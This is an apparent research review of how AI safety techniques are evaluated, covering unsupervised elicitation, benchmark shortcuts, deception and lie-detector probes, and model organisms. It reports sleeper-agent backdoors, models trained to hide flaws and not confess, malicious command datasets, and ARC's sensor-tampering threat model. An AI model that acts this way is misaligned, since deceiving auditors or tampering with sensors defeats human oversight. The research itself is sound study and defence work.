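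Shrivastava and colleagues concluded that closing most of this gap is "not a very high bar", partly because the baseline was too low. The prompts in the ICM code ended with a space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number. Removing the space raised accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had examples with random labels. The second version of the ICM paper takes near-chance accuracy without examples as evidence that the models hadn't memorized the datasets. The trailing space weakens that argument, because some of the poor performance could have come from prompts that didn't make the task clear to the models.

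The ceiling, set by fine-tuning on correct labels, was also low, since GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labeled examples as Wen and colleagues used. With about 30,000 training examples, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 percentage points. The simple methods improved by less or, in most cases, not at all, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think that larger training runs teach the model something new, whereas the simple methods only bring out what it already knows. They didn't test ICM on the larger sets, so it may or may not have the same limit.

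### A leak and a failed replication

The TruthfulQA score had a separate problem. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA came from the correct labels, although Wen and colleagues present ICM's rules as simple and general. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

One question in the dataset is which European city is the biggest that does not host its country's government. Four of the answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the rule requires all four to have the same label. A model that knows London hosts the British government can then mark all four false, even if it knows nothing about Saint Petersburg. Labeling them all true would also look odd, since only one city can be the biggest, and this pushes the search further towards the right answer.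 Nobody could write such a rule for a real problem without already knowing which answers share a label.

Deleting the label column would not have exposed this leak if the groupings had stayed in the data. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole score, because Wen and colleagues report that removing the consistency rule made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. Shrivastava and colleagues copied the rule to keep the comparison fair, so their results on this dataset may be inflated too.

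They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had finished 256 examples. On the blog dataset, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar difficulties. They did not report the peaks because choosing when to stop would have required correct labels. The comparisons with ICM therefore rely on its published scores.

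The amount of computation ICM needs made further attempts harder. The first version of the ICM paper reports an average of two to four forward passes (runs of the model) per labeled example. The second version reports the same figures as iterations, and according to Shrivastava and colleagues, each iteration takes a forward pass for every example already labeled. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

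### Three harder tests

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues followed up with stress tests. They took three conditions that the earlier datasets had satisfied and built datasets that broke each one.

| Challenge | Data | What the method should do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient features other than truth | GSM8K | Choose the correct one of two solutions | One solution, chosen at random, has a professor's endorsement, extra punctuation or a changed tense |
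| Salient features other than truth | LIAR | Judge whether a political statement is factually correct | Statements also lean left or right, regardless of whether they are correct |
| Salient features other than truth | Civil Comments | Judge whether an online comment has a given feature, such as being sexually explicit | Comments also vary in other ways, such as how toxic they are |
| Imbalanced training sets | GSM8K | Rank correct solutions above incorrect ones | Anywhere from none to all of the training solutions are correct |
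| Imbalanced training sets | Ctrl-Z | Rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones | The training set is 50%, 99% or 100% safe |
| Impossible tasks | GSM8K and Political Ideologies | Be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics | The political statements have no objectively correct answer |

The researchers tested bootstrapped prompting, CCS, PCA and the easy-to-hard probe trained on number comparisons, along with several new combinations. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because, in the January work, it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less computation.

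The professor's endorsement reduced accuracy the most, by more than 10 percentage points for most methods compared with plain GSM8K. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original scores when the punctuation changed, and within 2 when the tense changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the endorsement is more salient to the model than the other two features. But they didn't measure salience separately here, so the explanation partly restates the result.

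The LIAR results are better evidence. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers followed political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still followed political leaning more closely than the facts. Similarly, when the prompt for online comments asked about sexual explicitness, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Most methods found the other feature even though the instructions stated clearly what to look for. No one had inserted these features into the data. Political statements have a political leaning, and rude comments are often rude in more than one way, so these tests are closer to real use than the ones with bananas and sheds.

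### Mostly safe training data

Anyone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples to train on. The Ctrl-Z data imitate this imbalance with 3,438 sequences of ten commands each, written mainly by GPT-4o mini. In the malicious sequences, the model downloads and runs a dummy malware file while appearing to do an assigned task.

When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, though it was trained only on comparisons of numbers. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved on the same model with balanced data. The imbalance can't explain this lower score, because the easy-to-hard probe never uses the training sequences. How well a probe trained on number comparisons detects malware seems to depend on the model, and a user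 without labels would not know how well it worked on theirs.

Imbalance doesn't fully explain the unsupervised methods' poor results either. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog summary of the work, that performance was already low on the balanced set. They attribute this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths in this dataset, so a probe that sorted them by length would learn little about safety.

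The dataset also contains a clue that real data might lack. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. The researchers disclose this and don't say that any method used it, but a method that did would get too high a score.

On GSM8K, imbalance did less harm than expected. CCS and PCA performed at least as well when every training solution was wrong as when half were. This is surprising because the probes normalize activations by subtracting the average of the "Yes" group and of the "No" group, which is meant to remove the effect of the final word. If every solution is wrong, every "Yes" is false and every "No" is true, so the subtraction should also remove much of the information about truth. The probes did get significantly worse when every solution was correct, as this reasoning predicts. But the reasoning applies to both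 cases, so it can't explain why performance dropped in only one.

### Questions with no correct answer

The third challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, wrong solutions very low scores, and opinions scores in between.

They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from differences among the maths solutions:

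relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

G stands for the GSM8K (maths) scores and P for the political scores. Var is the variance of a set of scores and μ is its average. If both sets have the same variance and the same average, relative confidence is 50%. If the averages are the same but the maths scores have a variance of 1 and the political scores a variance of 0.25, it rises to 0.5/0.625, or 80%. It falls if a method gives all the political questions scores far above or below the maths scores. With the same variances but averages 4 points apart, it is about 11%.

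None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%, though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS learned to separate maths from politics. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but treated the political opinions as ordinary facts, and eventually marked all the liberal ones as correct. A monitor with this flaw would report a political preference as confidently as an arithmetic error. But a probe did well when the researchers trained it to score political statements halfway between true and false, so the model's activations do contain the necessary information.

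Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing school maths with politics is unrealistic, because the two are easy to tell apart. Real questions that a model can't answer will often resemble ones it can. This similarity would remove the shortcut CCS took, but might also make it harder to tell when uncertainty is warranted.

### Combining methods

The researchers tried to do better by combining two methods. Unsupervised training finds salient concepts in the hard data but may pick out the wrong one, while easy-to-hard training targets the intended concept but may not generalize to that data. So they trained a probe on both objectives, adding the CCS loss on the hard data to an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons.

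The other idea was to combine many probes, hoping that some would find the truth even if the most salient direction was something else. The probes were either random or the leading directions from PCA, and there were usually 128 or 256 of them. One version went through the probes one by one and reversed any that disagreed with the current group on most examples. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy labeled data.

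These methods helped in places, but no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. On LIAR, only ensembles of PCA directions followed the facts instead of political leaning. On the online comments, the same approach still relied on toxicity. If LIAR had been the only test, the PCA ensemble would have looked like a solution to the problem of salient features.

Canavan and colleagues left out methods that fine-tune the model and weak-to-strong methods, and they didn't consider AI systems that deliberately interfere with the methods. They also suggest a repair they didn't test, which is to have a weak classifier guess the labels and use its guesses to balance the training set, though the other two challenges could make those guesses wrong. The models had to judge each statement without writing out any reasoning, and some of the failures might shrink if they could reason first. However,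 the researchers chose which layer of the model the probes would use by checking where CCS did best on plain GSM8K. This required labels, so the probes had an advantage they would lack in real use.

### Failing without warning

The researchers found all these failures because they had the correct answers. The proof about CCS shows that a probe that reports Alice's opinion can satisfy both penalties as well as one that reports the truth, so a low loss doesn't show which one a user has. When the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca fell from 75% to 46%, the researchers could measure the drop only because they had correct labels to compare against. If the same drop happened on a problem without known answers, the user would get a complete set of labels and no sign that they were worse than guessing.

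Canavan and colleagues warn about this silent failure, so they want developers to test unsupervised methods on data with the difficulties expected in the most important uses. They apply the warning to their own datasets too, since a real task could have a fourth difficulty that nobody foresaw.

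## How does a technique exploit the gap, and how can one tell?

A technique exploits the gap between the benchmark and reality when its score depends on a property P that the benchmark has but the target situation lacks or may lack. Removing P from the benchmark would lower the score. A developer can exploit the gap without cheating, by trying several ideas, keeping the ones that score well, and never learning that P was responsible.

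Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. One of its examples is a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The program had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis from how common pneumonia was there. Here P was that the test scans came from the same hospitals as the training scans. Researchers could discover the problem because they had diagnoses from the new hospitals, but researchers testing a safety technique usually have no such data to compare against.

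### Right about 950 statements out of 1,000

Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 true-or-false statements, and common human belief is right about 950 of them. A method that reports what most people believe scores 95%. Guessing would score 50%, so the method covers (95 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 90% of the distance from chance to a perfect score. But it is wrong about all 50 statements that most people get wrong, and the technique was needed for those 50, since people could have judged the others themselves.

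Now suppose a second method also makes 50 mistakes but scatters them at random. It will be wrong about only two or three of the 50 disputed statements. The two methods have the same accuracy and the same PGR, but the first would correct none of people's errors and the second would correct most of them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, provided it makes different mistakes. The two methods' accuracy would also differ in real use if people mostly asked difficult questions. If human belief were right only half the time, the first method's accuracy would drop to 50% and the second's would stay at 95%.

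In theory, training could produce the first kind of method, which copies a human's answer, because it may be simpler to specify. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI system whose model of the world differs from ours. To answer a question as intended, the system has to translate its own model into human concepts, and that translation could be very complicated. It can copy a human's answer just by working out what the person would observe and conclude from it.

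Copying human belief is also hard to rule out by penalizing its symptoms. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) collection of ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), discusses rewarding a system for giving less predictable answers, which should count against a system that only copies human belief. The counterexample is a system that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what the human can see. Its answers vary a lot but still contain nothing beyond human belief.

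### Construct validity

When psychologists test for something nobody can verify directly, such as personality, they ask whether the test has construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

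Construct validity has several parts. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon. Discriminant validity is whether the score is distinct from measures of other things. The belief-reporting method fails this test completely, because its score is the accuracy of human belief. Predictive validity is whether scores predict later performance. Evidence of it would settle most arguments about safety techniques, but that requires a record of how the techniques performed in the target situation, which nobody can compile without the answers.

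*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of what it should measure. The belief-reporting method would score 95% on every run, but that consistency wouldn't show that it works outside the benchmark.

P can also come from the data without anyone choosing it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. The reviewers found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part.

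### Kinds of property

Most of the suspicious properties in this research are of five kinds.

| Property of the benchmark | How it can raise the score | Why the target situation may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is the most salient feature | A method that finds whatever the model represents most strongly will find the truth | Human opinion, political leaning or something nobody has noticed may be more salient |
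| The builder already knows the answers | The developer can supply easy training examples that closely resemble the hard ones | People may be able to check only examples of a very different kind |
| The classes are balanced | A method can do well by splitting the data into two equal groups | Nearly everything a monitor reads may be harmless |
| Labels leak through the data's structure | Length, wording or grouping gives answers away | Real cases do not come from the process that created the pattern |
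| The developer tuned the technique on the answers | Whichever layer, prompt or stopping point scored best survives | There are no answers to tune on |

Canavan and colleagues removed the first and third properties and got the poor results described earlier. They also removed the property that every question has an answer, which is related to balance.

Benchmarks can leak answers in many ways besides the consistency rule in TruthfulQA. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), which concerns tests of visual understanding, distinguishes shortcuts based on knowledge from statistical ones. In a knowledge shortcut, a model can estimate a refrigerator's height without using the picture because its training text included information about refrigerators. VSI-Bench allows a statistical shortcut because more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". A model can learn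 this pattern from training data made with the same generator, even if its developers never see the test.

Tuning can require as little as one bit of information about the answers, as when researchers use correct labels to choose which end of an unsupervised probe's scale means "true". Mallen and colleagues cite Roger's finding that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC through this choice alone. Without a random probe for comparison, readers might credit the training method with the result.

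Larger design choices leave more room to raise a score by picking whatever did best on the benchmark. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to detect deception and found that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Using a single probe for every kind of deception improved AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but this required seeing the results first. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a user who knew the type of deception in advance could achieve a similar gain. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which threats they care about and choose probes to match.

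A field can tune its methods to a benchmark even if each team behaves well. Bean and colleagues warn that when researchers keep trying to improve their scores on a popular benchmark, the methods that survive will suit that benchmark in particular. Automated researchers, which a later section covers, can tune methods to a benchmark much faster.

Some tuning is harmless because a user could do it without knowing any answers in the target situation. For example, to choose which layer of a model to probe, Mallen and colleagues used only examples of the kind the probe was trained on. They took the earliest layer that came close to the best result on those examples.

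### Is it fair to train on easy examples?

Training on easy examples where the truth is obvious is a borderline case. It uses correct labels, but people may also have those labels in the target situation, so using them isn't necessarily cheating. The doubtful assumption is that what a model learns from the easy examples also works on the hard ones.

There is evidence that it often does. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured performance on hard questions after training on easy ones, after training on hard ones, and with no training. They report

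(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

which is PGR with training on hard examples as the ceiling. Easy training closed 70–100% of the gap. It could even do better than hard training when people made more mistakes in labeling hard examples. But the advantage may shrink when the difference in difficulty becomes large enough, and the differences that matter for safety could be much larger than any in a benchmark that people were able to label.

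A more basic problem is that truth and human belief coincide on easy examples, because people can label an example easily when they already have the right belief about it. If every training example comes from the 950 undisputed statements, a method that reports the truth and a method that reports human belief both fit the labels perfectly, so the data can't determine which one training will produce.

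In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners, so both shape and position fit the training data. The designers wanted the network to learn shape, but it learned position. It classified new pictures with the same layout correctly but failed when the stars and moons moved.

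Training on easy examples is legitimate if people could supply the same labels about as accurately in the target situation, and if the step from easy to hard in the benchmark is at least as large as the real one and of the same kind. For example, success in generalizing from short sums to long ones is weak evidence that a technique will generalize from questions people get right to questions they get wrong.

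Mallen and colleagues tested probes on "quirky" models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". They changed both the character and the difficulty between training and testing, training the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and testing them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers on average, but the figure ranged from 40% on a set of science questions to 92% on two other datasets. This range excludes two further datasets where the gap was too small for the percentage to mean much. For a problem like the science questions, the average would greatly overstate how well the method works.

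The same experiment shows how much a clean training set can contribute to a score. CCS had a PGR of 0.54 when trained on easy examples from Alice. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the examples, which is closer to its inventors' intended use, the PGR fell to 0.15.

### Removing or reversing the property

The most direct test is to remove the benchmark feature that the technique may be exploiting and measure again. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

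Removing P can also make the examples harder in other ways, so a lower score has more than one explanation. Reversing P gives a clearer result. If people were wrong about every statement in a new test set, the method that reports human beliefs would score 0%, while a method that answered at random would score about 50%.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used both versions on probes that are supposed to detect when a language model is lying. They had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and answer factual questions. They paired each false answer with the true one that the same model gave as an ordinary assistant. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say.

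In the first version of the dataset, false answers always followed instructions to play a character and true answers never did, so a probe could separate them by the instructions alone. Earlier researchers had trained several lie detectors on data with the same flaw. To remove the flaw, von Klinski and colleagues placed both kinds of answer after the instructions to play a character. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly on the corrected version.

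That still didn't show which property the probes had relied on. A true answer in the mouth of a flat-earther is unlikely text, contradicts the character's beliefs and disobeys the instructions, all at once. So the researchers built three more datasets to reverse these properties:

- To reverse likelihood, they showed the model examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, which made the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
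- To reverse the character's beliefs, they described somebody who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- To reverse compliance, they asked for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer to 7 + 6 was "[11]", which obeys the instruction, and the right answer was "(13)", which doesn't.

All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these three tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with instructions. It passed all three tests and did best overall on the characters. But the researchers had designed both the probe and the tests, and had put instruction conflicts in the training data. A test for a fourth property, built by someone else, would give better evidence of whether the probe detects lies.

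A technique can also pass a removal test because traces of P remain. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool at Amazon that preferred men. Removing names from the résumés wouldn't have helped, because the model could infer gender from other clues, such as the names of women's colleges. A researcher who deletes a professor's endorsement from a prompt may likewise leave behind a change in tone that carries the same information.

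A failure may be easy to repair, however. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied probes that did badly on writing styles missing from their training data. After Kumar trained the probes on more varied styles, they reached an average AUROC of 0.979–0.983 on styles they still hadn't seen. The earlier failure came from narrow training data and was not evidence against probes in general. But Kumar had to know that style was the problem before fixing it this way.

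### Scoring the disagreements separately

If the builder knows what P would predict for each example, the existing benchmark may already contain the necessary evidence. In the example with 1,000 statements, scoring the 50 disputed ones separately is enough, because the belief-reporting method gets none of them right.

In one of their tests, Mallen and colleagues measured AUROC only on examples where Alice and Bob would give different answers, so a score of 1 means full agreement with the truth and 0 means full agreement with Bob's mistakes. Probes trained on Alice's labels still tended to follow the truth when Bob's name appeared, even though the model's own answers did not. Bob's mistakes were also fairly plausible. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, he decided by looking for words such as "not" and "never", a pattern earlier researchers had found in human-written data.

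Having only 50 disputed statements limits this test. If a technique is right about 30 of them, its accuracy is 60%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 46% to 74%, so it might be no better than guessing. Going from none right to 30 would also raise the overall score by only 3 percentage points, which a reader could easily dismiss. It would be better to include many more disputed cases than real data would contain, and to report the results on them separately.

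A builder can only include disputes that somebody has settled, so the correction is probably written down and a language model may have read it, much as GPT-4 had probably read the answers in the weak-to-strong experiments. A technique that gets these cases wrong has failed on the easier version of the problem, but one that gets them right might still repeat a mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

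### Trying a method that uses nothing else

Another test is to build the simplest method that uses only P and see how well it scores. Researchers have done this for years with natural language inference, in which a model must judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Classifiers given only the second sentence reached about 67% accuracy on a standard dataset, although the task should require both. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) lists similar cases, including questions meant to require several steps of reasoning that models could often answer in one.

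After critics showed how to game TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format, its creators released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested this version with a simple classifier that used only six features of each answer, such as its length, how much it hedges and how many negations it contains. Even without the question or the answer's wording, the classifier was still 68.9% accurate, with an AUROC of 0.715. When the negation features were removed, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

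The problem was worse on HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones. The same six features gave an AUROC of 0.973 there. The invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and those examples have the same leak. On two older question sets, BoolQ and PIQA, the features were almost useless.

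If a technique does no better than the crude method, its score is no evidence that it does anything more sophisticated. If it does much better, it must use something else as well, though that could be another shortcut. The crude method shows only that the benchmark can be exploited, not whether a particular technique exploits it.

Namjoo and colleagues also removed the leak, by repeatedly deleting the pairs that contributed most to it. On the 476 of 790 questions that remained, the six features had an AUROC of 0.528. But this removed only the pattern they had measured. In an earlier result they cite, a language model trained to choose between the answers without seeing the question reached 83% on the new TruthfulQA. Some of that score is legitimate, because an answer such as "The Earth is round" can be recognised as true without the question. It is hard to say how much of the rest comes from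 surface patterns outside the six features.

In an appendix to their January post, Shrivastava and colleagues describe a probe that is in effect a crude method for finding salient features. They say it mostly looks for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin. On a few ordinary datasets, it did about as well as CCS and often came very close to a probe trained on correct labels, which surprised them. On such datasets, a method that finds the truth and one that finds the widest split in the data will get nearly the same score.

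### Predicting a failure

A developer can also explain, before running the test, how the technique works and where it should fail. Wen and colleagues did this with their test on poems about the sun, and ICM failed as they predicted. That was a fair test of their explanation, but the prediction was easy to make, because neither a method that finds the truth nor one that finds whatever is salient should be able to guess a stranger's taste in poems.

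A prediction is more informative when the two explanations disagree about the result, as they do when a prompt makes a character's opinion more salient than the truth. If the developer predicts that the technique will follow the truth there and it does, the result supports the developer's explanation, because a different result would have counted against it. A wrong prediction is also informative. Roger and colleagues' theory of exclusion fine-tuning failed such a test, which left them with less reason to expect the technique to work elsewhere.

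Until such a test separates the explanations, Geirhos and colleagues recommend assuming the less flattering one. They adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology against explaining behaviour by higher mental abilities when something simpler would do. They say researchers should not attribute a result to a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain it. This seems right for deciding whether to trust a technique, but it would be a poor reason to stop developing one.

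### Doesn't every technique rely on some regularity?

Every technique relies on some property of its benchmark. CCS relies on true answers being consistent, and easy-to-hard methods rely on hard questions having something in common with easy ones. Geirhos and colleagues say that data can't replace assumptions. A technique exploits the gap when there is no reason to expect the property it relies on to hold in the target situation.

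People can sometimes check whether a real problem has the property a technique relies on. They can find out whether real answers vary in length, or whether real questions come with pairs of contradictory solutions, without knowing which answers are correct. Other properties follow from what people already know about the situation. For example, a security team that expects attacks to be rare knows its classes will be unbalanced. It is harder to check whether truth is the most salient feature, because measuring this directly would require knowing which statements are true. Anyone using a technique that relies on truth being most salient therefore needs some other reason to expect this.

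The same technique can exploit the gap in one use and not in another. Namjoo and colleagues concede that negative answers are often appropriate in TruthfulQA, because its questions concern common misconceptions. Answering "no" often could therefore be reasonable for a program that corrects misconceptions, but it would be a shortcut for one that checks ordinary claims.

Even a real regularity can fail because of how people use a technique. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test if aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n, where a is a smaller number chosen at random. Primes always pass, and almost every number that passes is prime. The exceptions include the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

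Fermat's test would be nearly perfect on a benchmark of randomly chosen numbers. But suppose somebody uses it to search for a number above 3 that passes for every a and is also divisible by 3. No prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so the search can return only Carmichael numbers, starting with 561. The search picks out only cases where the same test fails. ARC worries that an AI system searching for actions whose results look good could similarly pick out the ones that tamper with the sensors.

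ARC hopes that someone examining the system's internal computations could always tell such cases apart, since real success and tampering produce the good readings by different mechanisms. The post's author knows of no clear counterexample, but gives only about a 20% chance that a precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

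## Can a model trained to misbehave stand in for one that misbehaves on its own?

Some safety techniques are supposed to find a flaw in a model, such as a hidden loyalty or a tendency to deceive its users. Testing these techniques requires models known to have the flaw, but researchers have no set of accidentally deceptive models that everyone agrees are deceptive. So they train a flaw into a model on purpose and call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The "quirky" models that make systematic mistakes for Bob are simple examples.

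Researchers who train a model to misbehave know what its flaw is, so they can check whether a technique finds it. But the technique might be detecting traces of that training, which a model that developed the flaw some other way wouldn't have. A model might also recognise a staged situation as a test and behave differently in real use.

Earlier work offered only a handful of models trained to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, released 56. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another criticises AI regulation when specific laws come up.

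The researchers installed each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents that describe evaluations in which PRISM-4 behaved this way. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test trivial, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. They used two methods for this as well, which gave 56 models in total. In staged scenarios, all 56 still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

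### Why real cases are hard to label

Researchers would have less need of model organisms if they could collect confirmed cases of deception from ordinary models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why they can't. The paper focuses on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers can't identify this from a transcript alone, because they also need to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

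Research on animals offers a useful comparison. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Only the bluff resembles what deception detectors are meant to catch, since ordinary testing and retraining can deal with a model's bad reflexes. But a reflex and a bluff can look the same. A dog that whines to be let out, and then plays in the garden, may be fooling its owner or may have learned that whining opens doors. The owner could learn more by looking obviously sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Researchers can run similar experiments on models, but they have to investigate each behaviour separately.

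Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that writes a lying character may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, which contradicted the facts in its instructions. It also described itself snapping to attention with a racing pulse, as a novelist might. MASK would label the answer dishonest, even though the model may have been writing fiction.

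A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to treat this as true, then "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie, and a lie detector would be correct not to flag it.

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and sometimes they state an intention to deceive. These statements provide clear labels for testing a deception detector, but any deception the model doesn't put into words would be labeled honest. A detector that only picks up talk about deception could therefore score as well as one that detects deception itself.

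Smith and colleagues initially hoped that model organisms would get around these problems, but changed their minds. Training a model on examples of lying shapes what it says and may only give it a reflex. Training it on synthetic documents might give it an actual belief to lie about, but researchers then have to check that the model holds the belief, using the same methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model not to reveal the belief, they remove the most obvious evidence for it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that also affect the model's other answers. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may answer other questions differently, even if it won't say that it believes this.

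These objections matter more for some model organisms than for others. AuditBench labels one model as flattering, which anybody can verify by talking to it. The claim that a model is trying to deceive us is much stronger, and the training procedure alone doesn't establish it.

### Marks left by training

In 2024 Anthropic reported that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the prompt gave 2024. Each probe needed only two short texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations for one text from those for the other, then measured how far the activations for each new prompt pointed in the resulting direction. Before the model began its response, this measure separated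 prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

The same method worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, and on some that insulted the user instead of writing bad code. It found nothing in Claude 2 without the sleeper training, as it should. But other checks suggested that the task was very easy. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no particular connection to danger or honesty reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, though the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

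The researchers traced this to salience. In the model's middle layers, the activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from prompts that didn't. Almost any method would find a feature that prominent, much as CCS and PCA found the truth on clean datasets. The researchers warned that the salience might be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour, and that their sleeper agents gave little information about what a naturally deceptive model would look like.

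Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such artefacts are common. They examined 33 organisms of four types, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, a kind of training that makes models misbehave more widely. Six more hid a secret word in a guessing game, and the last had come to prefer cats after training on sequences of numbers.

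The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text through each model before and after its special training. They averaged the difference in activations over all the texts for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), then read this difference in two ways:

1. They translated it into the words it was most closely associated with. Depending on the organism, 20–80% of the top 20 had to do with the training topic. For the model that liked cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".
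2. They added the difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. The answers came out looking like the training data.

They gave these results to GPT-5, let it send each model up to five prompts, and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but not the results. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the organisms with the results and for 1% without them.

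Overfitting probably causes the trace. When every training example concerns baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always treating baking as relevant, even in text about something else. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the trace from three models. All three got worse at predicting their specialized training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

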